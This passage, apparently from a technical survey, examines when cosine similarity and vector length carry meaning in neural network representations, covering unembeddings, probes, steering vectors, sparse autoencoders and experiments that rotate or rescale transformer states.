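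The cosines between a softmax classifier's unembeddings do not determine which rankings of its labels are possible. Nielsen and Grivas give two models with the same cosines between unembeddings, one of which can never rank a particular label first. The order of two labels depends on the sign of the hidden state's dot product with the difference between their unembeddings. Nielsen and Grivas prove that the cosines between all such differences are enough to determine the possible rankings.

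Length alone can cause this. Suppose four tokens have the unembeddings (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, 1). In the state (1, 1), the fourth token has the highest logit, 2. If we shorten its unembedding to (0.4, 0.4), all cosines stay the same, but the vector now lies inside the triangle formed by the other three. Its logit is always a weighted average of theirs, so no state can make it the most probable token.

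### Stretching states and unembeddings

The decision direction isn't safe from every change of this kind. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, combine the shift with a second freedom. Multiply every state by an invertible matrix M and every unembedding by the inverse transpose of M:

$$(Mh)\cdot(M^{-\top}u)=h^\top M^\top M^{-\top}u=h\cdot u .$$

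All logits stay the same. Differences of unembeddings change in the same way as the unembeddings, so margins and contributions also stay the same, but cosines generally change.

The state (1, 1) and the unembedding (1, −0.5) have a dot product of 0.5 and a cosine of 0.32. Stretching the first axis tenfold for states and shrinking it tenfold for unembeddings gives (10, 1) and (0.1, −0.5). The dot product is still 0.5, but the cosine falls to 0.10. Multiplying the original state by the matrix with rows (2, −1.5) and (0, 0.5), and the original unembedding by that matrix's inverse transpose, turns both vectors into (0.5, 0.5). Their dot product is still 0.5, but their cosine is 1.

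A suitable matrix can generally change any positive cosine between a state and a decision direction to any other positive value up to 1. The dot product stays fixed, so the matrix can't change the cosine's sign or make a zero cosine nonzero. A cosine of 0.1 may therefore reflect the model's coordinates rather than its behaviour, though exact orthogonality to a decision direction does reflect its behaviour.

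*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) works out which comparisons between vectors stay the same when an invertible linear map is applied to a model's hidden states. A difference of means is a displacement between states, so it changes by the same map. A probe reads from states, so its weights must change by the inverse transpose to keep its output the same, as a decision direction does. Software stores probes and displacements as lists of d numbers, so they look interchangeable. The map preserves the dot product of a probe with a displacement, but it can change the dot product of two displacements. Only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, alone or combined, preserve all cosines.

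In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) measured the size of these changes in two small image classifiers, multiplying the last hidden states by a matrix and the final weights by its inverse. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the predictions stayed the same, as the algebra guarantees, but the cosines between pairs of states changed by 0.13 on average. In a network trained on small photographs, the average change was 0.05. Each state's ten nearest neighbours also changed, with an average overlap of 0.72 in both networks. Cain takes the overlap in the digits network to mean that 28% of the neighbours changed. But the measure divides the number of shared neighbours by the number in either list, so an overlap of 0.72 means that about 16% changed. The experiments don't show that training stretches states arbitrarily.

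### How normalisation restricts the stretch

Most such stretches would change the output of a real transformer, because they lengthen some states more than others. The states (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have norm 5, but after a tenfold stretch of the first axis their norms are 30.3 and 40.1. RMSNorm then divides the two states by different numbers, and no fixed matrix in the next block can reverse this for all states.

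A rotation preserves norms, so rotating a state before RMSNorm gives the same result as rotating it afterward. *ARO* (2026) describes how to rotate a whole model by rotating the output of every matrix that writes to the state and reversing the rotation in every matrix that reads from it. The rotated model computes the same function, and all cosines between its states stay the same. The cosines between states in a transformer are therefore much less arbitrary than Cain's argument about general networks suggests.

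LayerNorm needs an extra step because it removes the component along (1, 1, …, 1), a direction that a rotation would move. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) rewrites LayerNorm as RMSNorm by moving the subtraction of the mean into the neighbouring matrices.

The learned gains also prevent arbitrary rotations. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) proves that RMSNorm with these gains still allows reordering the axes and flipping their signs, neither of which affects a cosine. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the next matrix can absorb the gains, which makes arbitrary rotations possible again.

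At the last layer, however, the gains allow the stretch in the example. If a model stores its unembeddings separately from its input embeddings, we can multiply the first gain by ten and divide the first entry of every unembedding by ten without changing any logit. This changes the cosine between a decision direction and the final state taken after the gains. Gao and Gao avoid this problem by including the gains in the decision direction, because the product of gain and unembedding is the same in both versions of the model. Neither the stretch nor a rotation of the model changes the cosine between this product and the state before the gains.

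Attention heads have more of this freedom. A head computes a query vector and a key vector from the states, and their dot product determines how much one token attends to another. Yao and colleagues point out that multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose leaves attention unchanged, so the cosine between two keys is largely arbitrary. Rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys according to the tokens' positions, reduce this freedom but don't eliminate it.

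### The same problem in recommender systems

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, had already described this problem for the case where each axis is rescaled separately. They studied linear models that learn a vector for each user and each item, and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product. Stretching an axis for users and shrinking it by the same factor for items preserves every prediction but changes the cosines between items. In one case, one choice of scales gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero, while another gives very different cosines with the same predictions.

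The training penalty determines whether the cosine similarities between learned embeddings are unique. If training penalises only the size of the product of the user and item matrices, all scalings that preserve the product are equally good, though they can give different cosines. If it penalises the two matrices separately, one scaling is best and the cosines are unique. For example, a user entry of 4 and an item entry of 1 have the same product as 2 and 2, but their squares add up to 17 instead of 8, so the separate penalty favours 2 and 2. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these unique cosines measure similarity well. They prove their results only for linear models, but expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems because different layers may use different penalties.

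Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem is training with dot products and then comparing by cosine. He argues that training should keep the vectors at length 1 throughout, because rescaling them afterwards preserves any distortion from the arbitrary scales of the axes. Rescaling afterwards does preserve the distortion, but the proof that unit length removes the freedom to rescale the axes has a gap, because changes along different axes can cancel and leave the length the same. For example, the vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) have length 1 and a cosine of −0.28. Multiplying the first axis by 4/3 and the second by 3/4 gives (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), which still have length 1 but a cosine of 0.28.

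With enough items in varied directions, no axis-by-axis stretch preserves all the lengths, but other matrices can. In 4,096 dimensions, the symmetric matrix that determines lengths and angles has about 8.4 million free entries, while requiring unit length for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens imposes only 128,000 conditions on it. Requiring unit length for the unembeddings alone therefore leaves many ways to change their cosines.

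### Choosing a geometry

Park and colleagues respond to the ambiguity by choosing a geometry that fits the meanings of words. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other. Language and gender are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A causal inner product is a replacement for the dot product under which such concepts are orthogonal. Finding one directly would require the directions of a great many concepts, so Park and colleagues assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept is uncorrelated with the value of a separable one. This leads to the formula

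$$\langle a,b\rangle_C=a^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(u)^{-1}\,b ,$$

where Cov(u) is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings. It is equivalent to rescaling the space until the unembeddings vary equally in all directions, and then taking an ordinary dot product.

Suppose the four words are the whole vocabulary, with the unembeddings (0, 0) for "king", (2, 1) for "queen", (1, 2) for "roi" and (3, 3) for "reine". The change from male to female is (2, 1) and the change from English to French is (1, 2). Their ordinary cosine is 0.8, but their causal inner product is zero. If we stretch the first axis of the unembeddings tenfold, the ordinary cosine rises to 0.99, while the causal inner product stays at zero because the covariance matrix changes along with the vectors. Adding the same vector to every unembedding doesn't change the causal inner product either.

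Under these assumptions, the geometry also links the two kinds of vector that Yao and colleagues distinguish. It converts the direction that separates two outputs, such as "queen" and "king", into a direction that, when added to a state, changes the concept on which those outputs differ without changing separable concepts.

This choice of inner product is principled but not unique. Orthogonality imposes d(d − 1)/2 conditions on a matrix with d(d + 1)/2 free entries, which leaves d numbers undetermined. Park and colleagues set them all to 1 and acknowledge that they have no principle for this. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the same geometry. However, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this line of work, reports near-orthogonality almost everywhere, including where the theory gives no reason for it, so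 an observed right angle is weak evidence that the geometry has captured meaning.

For probes, the covariance of the states is a natural alternative. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) weights the cosine between two probes by the covariance of the test data. The result equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data, which no stretch of the states can change. Earlier work by Ying and colleagues used this weighted cosine to compare probes with a reference probe trained on a new kind of data. It predicted how well the probes would classify that data with an R² of 0.98. The newer paper extends the finding to more models and proves it for classes of equal size whose projections follow a normal distribution.

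### Steering vectors with the same effect

A cosine can also change without any change of coordinates, if several vectors have the same effect on the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, study vectors that researchers add to a state at an inner layer. For a small vector v, the logits change by approximately Jv, where each row of the matrix J is the gradient of one token's logit. If some other vector n satisfies Jn = 0, then

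$$J(v+n)=Jv+Jn=Jv ,$$

and v + n has the same effect as v to this approximation. Multiples of n give infinitely many such vectors, so the effect on the output doesn't single out one of them.

Let J be the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the hidden state, evaluated at a given state, and let n be a nonzero vector that J maps to zero. The gradient of the margin between any two logits is the difference of two rows of J, so n is orthogonal to every decision direction at that state. Adding n to a vector v can therefore change its cosine similarity with a decision direction, but not its dot product. For example, if the decision direction is (2, 0), v is (1, 0) and n is (0, 10), then v and v + n each add 2 to the margin to first order, but the cosine is 1 for v and about 0.1 for v + n.

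The proof assumes that the model is smooth enough for the linear approximation, that the prompts vary enough to reveal the concept, and that J is not zero. It also requires a nonzero vector n with Jn = 0, which exists only if the rank of J is below d. Venkatesh and Kurapath support this with earlier findings that large networks often have low effective rank, but they don't prove it. A low effective rank may mean only that some vectors have a very small effect, and a long enough vector of that kind could still change the output.

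J also differs between prompts. At the last layer, for instance, a small push along the state itself has no effect, but that direction is different for each prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath define two steering vectors as equivalent only if they give the same outputs for every prompt and strength, so n would have to satisfy Jn = 0 on all prompts. They establish the ambiguity only for small pushes on one prompt. Behaviour across many prompts might still single out one direction.

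## What measurements of activations show about angle and length

A trained model has fixed coordinates, so researchers can record its states on many prompts and measure their angles and lengths directly. The meaning of a measured cosine still depends on the other states the model produces. Almost all states can share one long component, which pushes the cosine between any two of them towards 1. States also vary far more along some directions than others, so two probes at right angles can give nearly the same readings.

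### Saturated cosines and centring

Suppose every state is the sum of a shared vector of length 12 and an individual vector of length 1 at right angles to it. If the individual parts of two states are unrelated, the states have a cosine of 144/145 = 0.993. If the individual parts have a cosine of 0.5, the states have a cosine of 0.997. The whole range from unrelated to identical therefore covers 0.007. For a shared part of length m, individual parts of length r and a cosine of ρ between the individual parts,

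$$\cos(h_1,h_2)=\frac{m^2+r^2\rho}{m^2+r^2}.$$

Ethayarajh described such a shared direction in 2019, in the vectors that language models compute for words in context. Researchers call the effect anisotropy, and *Bongard* reports a strong case of it. The model in that paper chooses among options supplied by a user and writes no text. Each question ends with a marker, and the last-layer state at that marker, called the decision state, has 2,560 entries. The paper compares the decision states of related inputs, with 256 pairs of each kind. One kind pairs a multiple-choice question with a yes/no question about the same evidence. It gave the average cosines mentioned earlier, 0.9949 for related states and 0.9929 for unrelated ones.

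Centring removes the part that the states share by subtracting their average before taking the cosine. The paper's comparison uses a separate average for each of the two kinds of input in a pair. The last column below gives the percentage of inputs whose partner had the highest centred cosine among 256 candidates. Guessing would find the partner 0.4% of the time.

| Pair | Raw cosine, related / unrelated | Centred cosine, related / unrelated | Partner found |
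|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 1.000 / 0.996 | 0.86 / 0.02 | 93.0% |
| Multiple-choice and yes/no question | 0.995 / 0.993 | 0.46 / −0.01 | 28.9% |
| Question and content of its answer | 0.936 / 0.929 | 0.30 / 0.05 | 0.8% |
| Search query and passage | 0.950 / 0.947 | 0.23 / −0.01 | 11.3% |
| Allocation problem and its solution | 0.995 / 0.995 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.0% |

The allocation problems have a higher raw cosine with their solutions than the search queries have with their passages. Centring reverses this order and shows that the 0.995 came entirely from the shared direction. But even a centred average gives little information about individual pairs. Questions and answers have a higher centred cosine than queries and passages, yet the right partner can be identified from the model's states far less often.

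Centring also doesn't show why two states are similar. Paraphrases score high partly because they share most of their words. A question and its logical complement, which depend on the same evidence, had a centred cosine of 0.94. On a separate set of held-out questions, the model at this stage of training answered only 44.8% of logical complements correctly, so similar states did not guarantee consistent answers.

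The average state can still affect the output. If it contributes 5 to the margin between two answers and the individual parts contribute between −2 and 2, the first answer wins on every prompt. From the centred states alone, it would look as if either answer could win. Centring helps to compare states with one another, but a state's contribution to the margin has to include the average.

### A decision state closer to the wrong option

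The clearest dissociation in *Bongard* comes from multiple-choice questions that the model answered with 99.6% accuracy. For each one, the researchers wrote two yes/no questions about the same evidence, one asking whether the correct option was the answer and the other asking whether a wrong option was. The decision state for the multiple-choice question had a centred cosine of 0.46 with the state for the yes/no question about the correct option, and 0.54 with the state for the one about the wrong option.

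If the model chose the option whose yes/no state was nearest, it would often choose the wrong one. But its scores come from a different calculation. Besides the decision state g, the model has a state $h_i$ for each option, which it computes at a marker after the option's text. The score of option i is

$$z_i=q\cdot h_i+\frac{(W_c h_i)\cdot(W_g g)}{16},$$

where q is a learned vector and the matrices $W_c$ and $W_g$ each reduce a state to 256 numbers. The margin between two options is the difference of their scores:

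$$z_1-z_2=q\cdot(h_1-h_2)+\frac{\big(W_c(h_1-h_2)\big)\cdot(W_g g)}{16}.$$

The decision state affects the choice between two options only through its dot product with a vector that depends on how the options differ. Its cosine similarity with the state for another question isn't part of that calculation.

Most of what determines that cosine has no direct effect on the score either. The 256 dimensions that $W_g$ picks out held only 11.9% of the variance of the centred decision states, compared with the 10% that a random 256 of the 2,560 dimensions would hold on average. Two decision states can therefore differ greatly in the other dimensions without any direct effect on the answer.

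The researchers then changed the angles by training the model further with an added loss that, after centring, pulls the decision state towards the correct option's state and away from the wrong one's. On questions not in these training pairs, the share where the decision state was nearer to the correct option's state rose from 23% to 77%. The average raw cosine between unrelated states fell from 0.993 to 0.48, so saturation is avoidable in such a model. Accuracy on the original multiple-choice questions could have risen by at most 0.4 percentage points.

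### Probes at right angles can agree

A probe's reading is the dot product of its weights with a state, plus a constant. How closely two probes' readings agree across prompts depends on the covariance matrix of the states, Σ, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. For probes with weights $p_1$ and $p_2$, the correlation of the readings is

$$\mathrm{corr}=\frac{p_1^\top\Sigma\,p_2}{\sqrt{p_1^\top\Sigma\,p_1}\;\sqrt{p_2^\top\Sigma\,p_2}} .$$

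This equals the cosine of the weights if the states vary equally in all directions. It is also the weighted cosine that Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte use to compare probes.

Suppose states have two uncorrelated entries, x with variance 100 and y with variance 1. The probes (1, 2) and (2, −1) are orthogonal, but their readings, x + 2y and 2x − y, both depend mostly on x because x is typically ten times as large as y. The readings have covariance 2 × 100 − 2 × 1 = 198 and variances 104 and 401, so their correlation is 198/√(104 × 401) = 0.97.

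Conversely, in the same space, the probes (1, 10) and (−1, 10) have a cosine of 0.98, but their readings, x + 10y and −x + 10y, are uncorrelated. This is because x and 10y both have variance 100, and the sum and difference of two quantities with equal variance are uncorrelated. Comparing only the weights is therefore misleading for both pairs, because it makes the first pair's readings seem unrelated and the second pair's seem nearly identical.

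A difference of means can point in a different direction from a probe's weights p. If states follow a normal distribution, subtracting the average state on prompts with a low reading from the average on prompts with a high reading gives a vector along Σp. For the two orthogonal probes above, these vectors point along (100, 2) and (200, −1), so their cosine is 0.9997, while the cosine between the probes' weights is 0.

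### The correctness and decision probes

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tests whether a model's willingness to stand by an answer is separate from the answer's correctness. Gemma 4 31B answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions. A later prompt showed the model its own answer and asked it either to commit, so that a fictitious user would see the answer, or to abstain. Kumaran recorded the model's internal state immediately after the answer, before it saw the later prompt, and trained one probe on that state to predict whether the answer was correct and another to predict whether the model would commit.

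At layer 38, the correctness probe had an AUROC of 0.66 and the decision probe had 0.94. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The cosine between the two probes' weights was −0.01, about as close to zero as the cosine between two random directions.

The cosine shows that adding a vector along one probe's weights to a state would barely change the other probe's reading. The two readings could still be correlated across prompts, because correlation also depends on the covariance of the states. The models' behaviour suggests some correlation. In each of the eight combinations of non-reasoning model and dataset that Kumaran tested, the models abstained more often after wrong answers than after correct ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points. Perfect probes for correctness and abstention would therefore have correlated readings,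 whatever the angle between their weights.

The weak correctness probe is another reason for caution, because noise in an estimated direction pushes its cosines towards zero, especially in thousands of dimensions. If two probes estimate the same direction, and each adds independent random noise three times as long as the true part, their expected cosine is about 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. A cosine near zero could therefore mean that the two properties have separate directions, or that at least one probe is too noisy to tell.

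The readings themselves give better evidence, which does not depend on the probes being orthogonal. Kumaran plotted every trial by its projections onto the two weight vectors and found that the four combinations of correct or wrong and commit or abstain occurred roughly independently. The correlation between the two projections would quantify this. The decision readings also formed two clusters about three standard deviations apart. The smaller cluster held 15.7% of the trials, close to the 15.3% on which the model later abstained. At the last token of the question, before the model had answered, the decision probe's best AUROC was only 0.68. The state after the answer therefore held far more information about the later choice than the state before it did, and far more than it held about correctness.

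Kumaran also computed two difference-of-means vectors, one between trials with high and low stated confidence, and one between trials with high and low confidence according to the answer's token probabilities. Across layers 31 to 40, the cosine between them was 0.35 to 0.48. This can't be compared directly with the −0.01 between the correctness and commitment probes, because the probes are a different kind of vector and represent different quantities. The two cosines therefore don't show that the two kinds of confidence are more closely related than correctness and commitment.

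### How a sparse autoencoder should score features

A sparse autoencoder identifies which of its features are present in a single state $x$. It usually does this by taking the dot product of $x$ with each feature's detection vector $k_i$, adding a constant and keeping only the highest scores. These scores depend on the angle between $x$ and $k_i$, but they also grow with the norm of $x$.

Suppose a feature's detection vector has length 1. One token's state has norm 50 and a cosine of 0.8 with that vector, and another token's state has norm 400 and a cosine of 0.15. Their scores are 40 and 60, so the second token scores higher despite its weaker alignment. BatchTopK, a common selection rule, makes this worse. To keep an average of 80 features per token, it keeps the 80 × N highest scores in a batch of N tokens, and most of those scores can come from tokens with long states.

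In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) argue that this rule fills autoencoders with features that detect the norm of a state rather than its content. They consider this a waste because normalisation removes the norm before the next block reads the state. Their alternative score is

$$s_i(x)=e^{b}\,\|x\|^{a}\cos(x,k_i)+b_i ,$$

where training sets the numbers a, b and $b_i$. At a = 0 the score is a cosine with a fixed scale, and at a = 1 it is a dot product with a detection vector of length 1, again up to scale. (The autoencoder first subtracts a constant vector from the state, which the formula leaves out.) With a = 0.26, the two tokens above would score about 2.2 and 0.7 before scale and constant, so the better-aligned token would win.

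Naihin and Stambler trained autoencoders with 65,536 features on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B. The standard and cosine-scored versions both explained about 77% of the variance of the states. They then classified texts from eight datasets by topic, language, profession and similar properties, using only the most useful feature for each task. Average accuracy was 66.7% for the standard autoencoder, 80.8% for cosine scoring with one shared exponent a, and 81.3% with a separate exponent for each feature.

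To find out what the standard autoencoder used its features for, Naihin and Stambler matched its features with those of the cosine-scored version when both their activations and their directions were similar. The standard autoencoder had 55,789 unmatched features, and 86% of their activations fell on the quarter of tokens with the longest states, compared with 57% for the unmatched cosine-scored features. On those long states, the standard autoencoder's reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the originals. These results support the criticism of the standard autoencoder, although Naihin and Stambler acknowledge that the features may carry some norm-related information that the eight datasets don't test.

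Much of the accuracy gap may come from how an autoencoder scores its directions rather than which directions it has learned. Scoring an already trained standard autoencoder's features by cosine raised accuracy from 69.4% to 76.3%, about the same as for an autoencoder trained with cosine scoring. Switching the cosine-trained autoencoder to standard scoring lowered accuracy from 76.6% to 69.8%. In both cases, the share of explained variance fell by about ten percentage points. They attribute about 87% of the gap to features that the standard autoencoder never learns. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the autoencoders in the switching experiment had a tenth of the training data of the main ones.

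Length was also necessary for reconstruction. An early version of the autoencoder that used cosine scores with no scale explained 0.9% of the variance, and 97% of its features stopped activating within the first few thousand training steps. Cosines are at most 1, while the states at that layer had a norm of about 407, so the autoencoder couldn't produce vectors of the right length. Adding a fixed scale raised the explained variance to 45%, and a learned dependence on the norm solved the rest of the problem.

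The exponents stayed small in the main experiment. The shared one reached 0.26, the separate ones averaged 0.08, and none exceeded 0.5. Naihin and Stambler take this as independent evidence against the dot product. However, all exponents started at zero, and at layer 27 the average grew with the amount of training data, from about 0.01 after 5 million tokens to 0.11 after 50 million and 0.36 after 500 million. Starting some runs at a = 1 would test whether training drives the exponents toward low values, which they leave to future work.

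The advantage has several limits:

- **Sentiment.** On product reviews, the standard autoencoder's best feature reached 91.5%, compared with 88.0% for the version with separate exponents. The suggested reason is that norm carries information about sentiment. But the version with one shared exponent reached 92.4%, so the evidence for this is thin.
- **Deep layers with LayerNorm.** In Pythia-2.8B, a separate test asked whether the cosine or the dot product better predicted the effect of removing a feature. The cosine won for all features at layer 8 but for only 40% at layer 24.
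- **Early layers.** In the same test on layer 9 of Qwen3-8B, the cosine won for about 44% of features. Cosine scoring nevertheless improved classification at that layer.
- **Individual features.** A language model that judged 1,000 features from each autoencoder found about a fifth of them interpretable in every version.

The score also leaves out RMSNorm's learned gains, which Naihin and Stambler propose including in a future version.

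### Overall norm and relative size

The title *Size Doesn't Matter* refers to the size of the whole state, but the size of a feature within the state still affects its cosine score. Suppose a state has components of 6, 2 and 3 along three orthogonal features of length 1. Its norm is √(36 + 4 + 9) = 7, so its cosines with the features are 0.86, 0.29 and 0.43, in the same proportions as the components.

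When features are orthogonal, the cosine between a state and a feature is therefore the feature's coefficient divided by the norm of the state. This is the relative length in the contribution formula after normalisation. The formula multiplies it by the cosine between the feature and the decision direction. If that second cosine is 0.05 for the first feature and 0.6 for the second, the products are 0.86 × 0.05 = 0.043 and 0.29 × 0.6 = 0.17. The second feature contributes about four times as much as the first, though it is about a third as long.

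For the same reason, the norm of a state can't change the ranking of features within one token, because it multiplies all their dot products equally. The norm does matter in comparisons between tokens. Naihin and Stambler tested this by giving every token its own fixed budget of features, so that longer states no longer reduced the number of features available to shorter ones. Cosine scoring still raised accuracy from 73.1% to 80.2%, a gain of 7.1 points, compared with 11.8 points under BatchTopK with the same amount of training. The gain probably remains because a classifier with one feature compares that feature's values across texts, and with dot products those values still depend on the norms of the states.

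### Comparing sets of inputs by cosine

In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) used cosine similarity to compare features with activations. They decomposed the activations inside feedforward blocks into features, each a weighted combination of a small set of neurons. They asked a language model to describe each feature from the texts that activated it most, then write five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. For each sentence, they took the highest cosine between the feature and any token's vector of neuron activations. The feature's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the average for the fitting sentences to the average for the neutral ones, so a positive score means that the feature responds more to its supposed concept.

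Shafran and colleagues preferred cosine to projection to put different methods on a comparable scale. Some of the sparse autoencoders they compared work on the outputs of feedforward blocks instead of on neuron activations, and vectors in the two spaces may differ in length. A constant difference in length would cancel in the ratio between fitting and neutral sentences, but differences between tokens would not. Suppose a token in a fitting sentence has an activation vector of norm 20 and a cosine of 0.4 with the feature, and a token in a neutral sentence has one of norm 100 and a cosine of 0.1. The projections are 8 and 10, so the neutral sentence looks like the better match, although the cosine is four times as large for the fitting sentence.

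More than three quarters of the features had positive scores across the layers and models tested. Cosine is suited to testing whether a pattern of neurons appears more in one set of texts than in another. The score does not measure how strongly the neurons fire or the direction of their output, both of which affect how much the feature contributes to a decision.

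## Experiments that change angle and length separately

To test whether a model's output depends on a state's direction, its norm or both, several studies from 2026 change one while holding the other fixed and measure how the output changes. Measuring states without changing them cannot show this.

### Matching a rotation to a rescaling

A rotation and a rescaling are only comparable if they are equally large. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, measure size by displacement, the straight-line distance δ between the old state and the new one. Multiplying a state h by a number α keeps its direction and moves it by |1 − α|‖h‖. Rotating it by an angle θ keeps its norm and moves it by ‖h‖√(2(1 − cos θ)). Setting both distances equal to δ gives

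$$\alpha=1\pm\frac{\delta}{\|h\|},\qquad \theta=\arccos\left(1-\frac{\delta^2}{2\|h\|^2}\right).$$

If a state has norm 20 and the displacement is 5, rescaling changes the norm to 15 or 25, and rotation turns the state by 14 degrees. Vardhan and Teja choose randomly between stretching and shrinking, and they rotate each state towards a random direction perpendicular to it.

The main model is Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, a dimension of 1,024 and LayerNorm. The experiments changed the states of all tokens at each of layers 8 to 15, where the states typically have norms of 15 to 25. Each run was repeated with five random seeds. One outcome was the loss, the average negative log-probability of the actual next token, on 281 sentences from Wikipedia. The other was accuracy on 200 pairs of sentences such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs", where the model has to give the grammatical sentence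 the higher probability. Without any change, the loss was 4.107 and the accuracy was 89.5%.

| Displacement | Loss increase, rotation | Loss increase, rescaling | Ratio | Accuracy points lost, rotation | Accuracy points lost, rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.009 | 42.9 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.983 | 0.042 | 23.2 | – | – |
| 5 | 3.757 | 0.700 | 5.4 | 1.6 | 20.4 |
| 10 | 7.061 | 3.262 | 2.2 | 12.4 | 33.5 |
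| 15 | 7.718 | 4.600 | 1.7 | 22.1 | 36.0 |
| 20 | 7.750 | 5.433 | 1.4 | – | – |

At displacement 1, rotation lowered the typical probability of the right token by about 31%, and rescaling lowered it by 1%. The ratio of rotation's effect to rescaling's shrinks at larger displacements, partly because rotation has already removed most of the model's ability to predict the right token. Rotation at displacement 10 raises the loss to 11.2, compared with about 10.8 for a model that gives each of Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens the same probability.

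The largest rescalings can also reverse a state's direction. For example, shrinking a state of norm 15 by 20 multiplies it by −1/3. Vardhan and Teja note that the displacement has to be smaller than the norm, and consider this satisfied because the norms are 15 to 25 and the largest displacement is 20. But the condition fails for states with norms of 20 or less.

In Pythia-1.4B the ratios were higher than in the smaller model, for example 24.4 compared with 5.4 at displacement 5. Vardhan and Teja suggest that larger models may rely more on direction. However, they used the same absolute displacements in both models. If the larger model's states are longer, a displacement of 5 is a smaller relative change there, and smaller changes give higher ratios in both models.

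### How rescaling a state does damage

Rescaling a state leaves all its cosines unchanged. *Layer Normalization* (2016), which introduced the method, showed that rescaling also leaves the output of LayerNorm unchanged. It is therefore not obvious why rescaling should do any damage.

The damage comes from the addition that follows. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) writes the update of a state as

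$$h_{\ell}=h_{\ell-1}+F_\ell(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{\ell-1})),$$

where $F_\ell$ stands for the attention and feedforward computations of layer ℓ. If we multiply $h_{\ell-1}$ by α, the layer receives the same normalised input and adds the same vector, but to a longer or shorter state. The result is

$$\alpha h_{\ell-1}+F_\ell=\alpha\left(h_{\ell-1}+\frac{F_\ell}{\alpha}\right),$$

which points in the same direction as if the state had kept its norm and the layer had added a vector 1/α times as long. For example, a layer that adds (0, 5) to the state (20, 0) turns it by 14 degrees. After stretching to (25, 0), the same addition turns it by only 11 degrees, and after shrinking to (15, 0) by 18 degrees. Rescaling therefore changes the angles of all later states, though in this example by much less than a rotation with the same displacement.

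*How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) reports the same effect in small trained models. A stack of attention blocks with LayerNorm but no running sum easily learned to ignore the scale of its input. In a full transformer, the running sum made the output depend on scale. Training partly compensated by making the attention outputs longer than the states they were added to, so those states had less influence on the result.

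The effect of rescaling a state should depend on how long the later additions are. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) points out that to overwrite the state, an addition must be about as long as the state itself. If each layer adds an independent vector of length 1, the state has a length of about √L after L layers, so the next layer's output would need to be about that long to overwrite it. Stretching a state therefore makes its existing content harder for later layers to overwrite, and shrinking it has the opposite effect. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the additions become much shorter relative to the state near the middle of the model and stay short until the last few layers. Rescaling a state just after the middle of that model may therefore do less harm than rescaling an earlier one.

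### What repeated changes do

Vardhan and Teja changed the states at eight layers in a row, so the displacements from rotating and rescaling match in size only at the first. If the blocks in between did not react to the changes, eight steps of length 5 in unrelated directions would move a state by about 5√8 ≈ 14, and so would eight steps up or down the same line at random. At layer 15, the rescaled states were 12.7 away from the undisturbed run's, close to this estimate, but the rotated states were 35.9 away, about the distance between two perpendicular vectors of norm 25. By the last layer, the distances were 38.9 for the rescaled states and 123.8 for the rotated ones.

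The blocks therefore amplified the rotations far more than the rescalings. Vardhan and Teja acknowledge that this mismatch contributes to the difference in loss, and also regard it as evidence that the network responds differently to the two kinds of error. The mismatch supports that view, but the ratio of 5.4 compares two sequences of eight changes and their consequences. Changing only one layer would give a cleaner comparison.

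Repeated rescaling can also erase the state. At displacement 10, shrinking a state of norm 20 twice in a row reduces it to zero, apart from what the layer in between adds. The model then loses most of what earlier layers had written to the state. This loss, rather than the wrong norm itself, may cause some of the damage at large displacements.

### The reversal on subject–verb agreement

On the grammar test, rescaling did more harm than rotation. Vardhan and Teja conclude that direction and norm have partly separate functions, with norm mattering more for syntax. They support this with a correlation of 0.142 between the norm of a token's state and the token's depth in its sentence's grammatical tree. Rescaling reduced the correlation to 0.036, while rotation reduced it to 0.126.

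This is weak evidence that the model uses the norm for grammar. A correlation of 0.142 accounts for only 2% of the variance, and random changes to a norm will weaken its correlation with anything, whereas a rotation preserves the norm by construction. A probe for parts of speech reached 81.6% accuracy on directions alone, compared with 82.3% on full states and 29.7% on norms alone. Guessing would give 16.7%.

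The reversal may instead reflect what the two tests measure. The loss depends on the probability of the right token among all tokens, while the grammar test depends only on which of two similar sentences is more probable. Damage that lowers both sentences' probabilities by the same factor raises the loss without affecting the grammar test. Random rotations in 1,024 dimensions may well damage the two sentences about equally. Rescaling either stretches or shrinks, so if the two sentences receive different random choices, one could be damaged far more than the other. Using the same random choices for both sentences would test this explanation.

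### Repairing attention and LayerNorm

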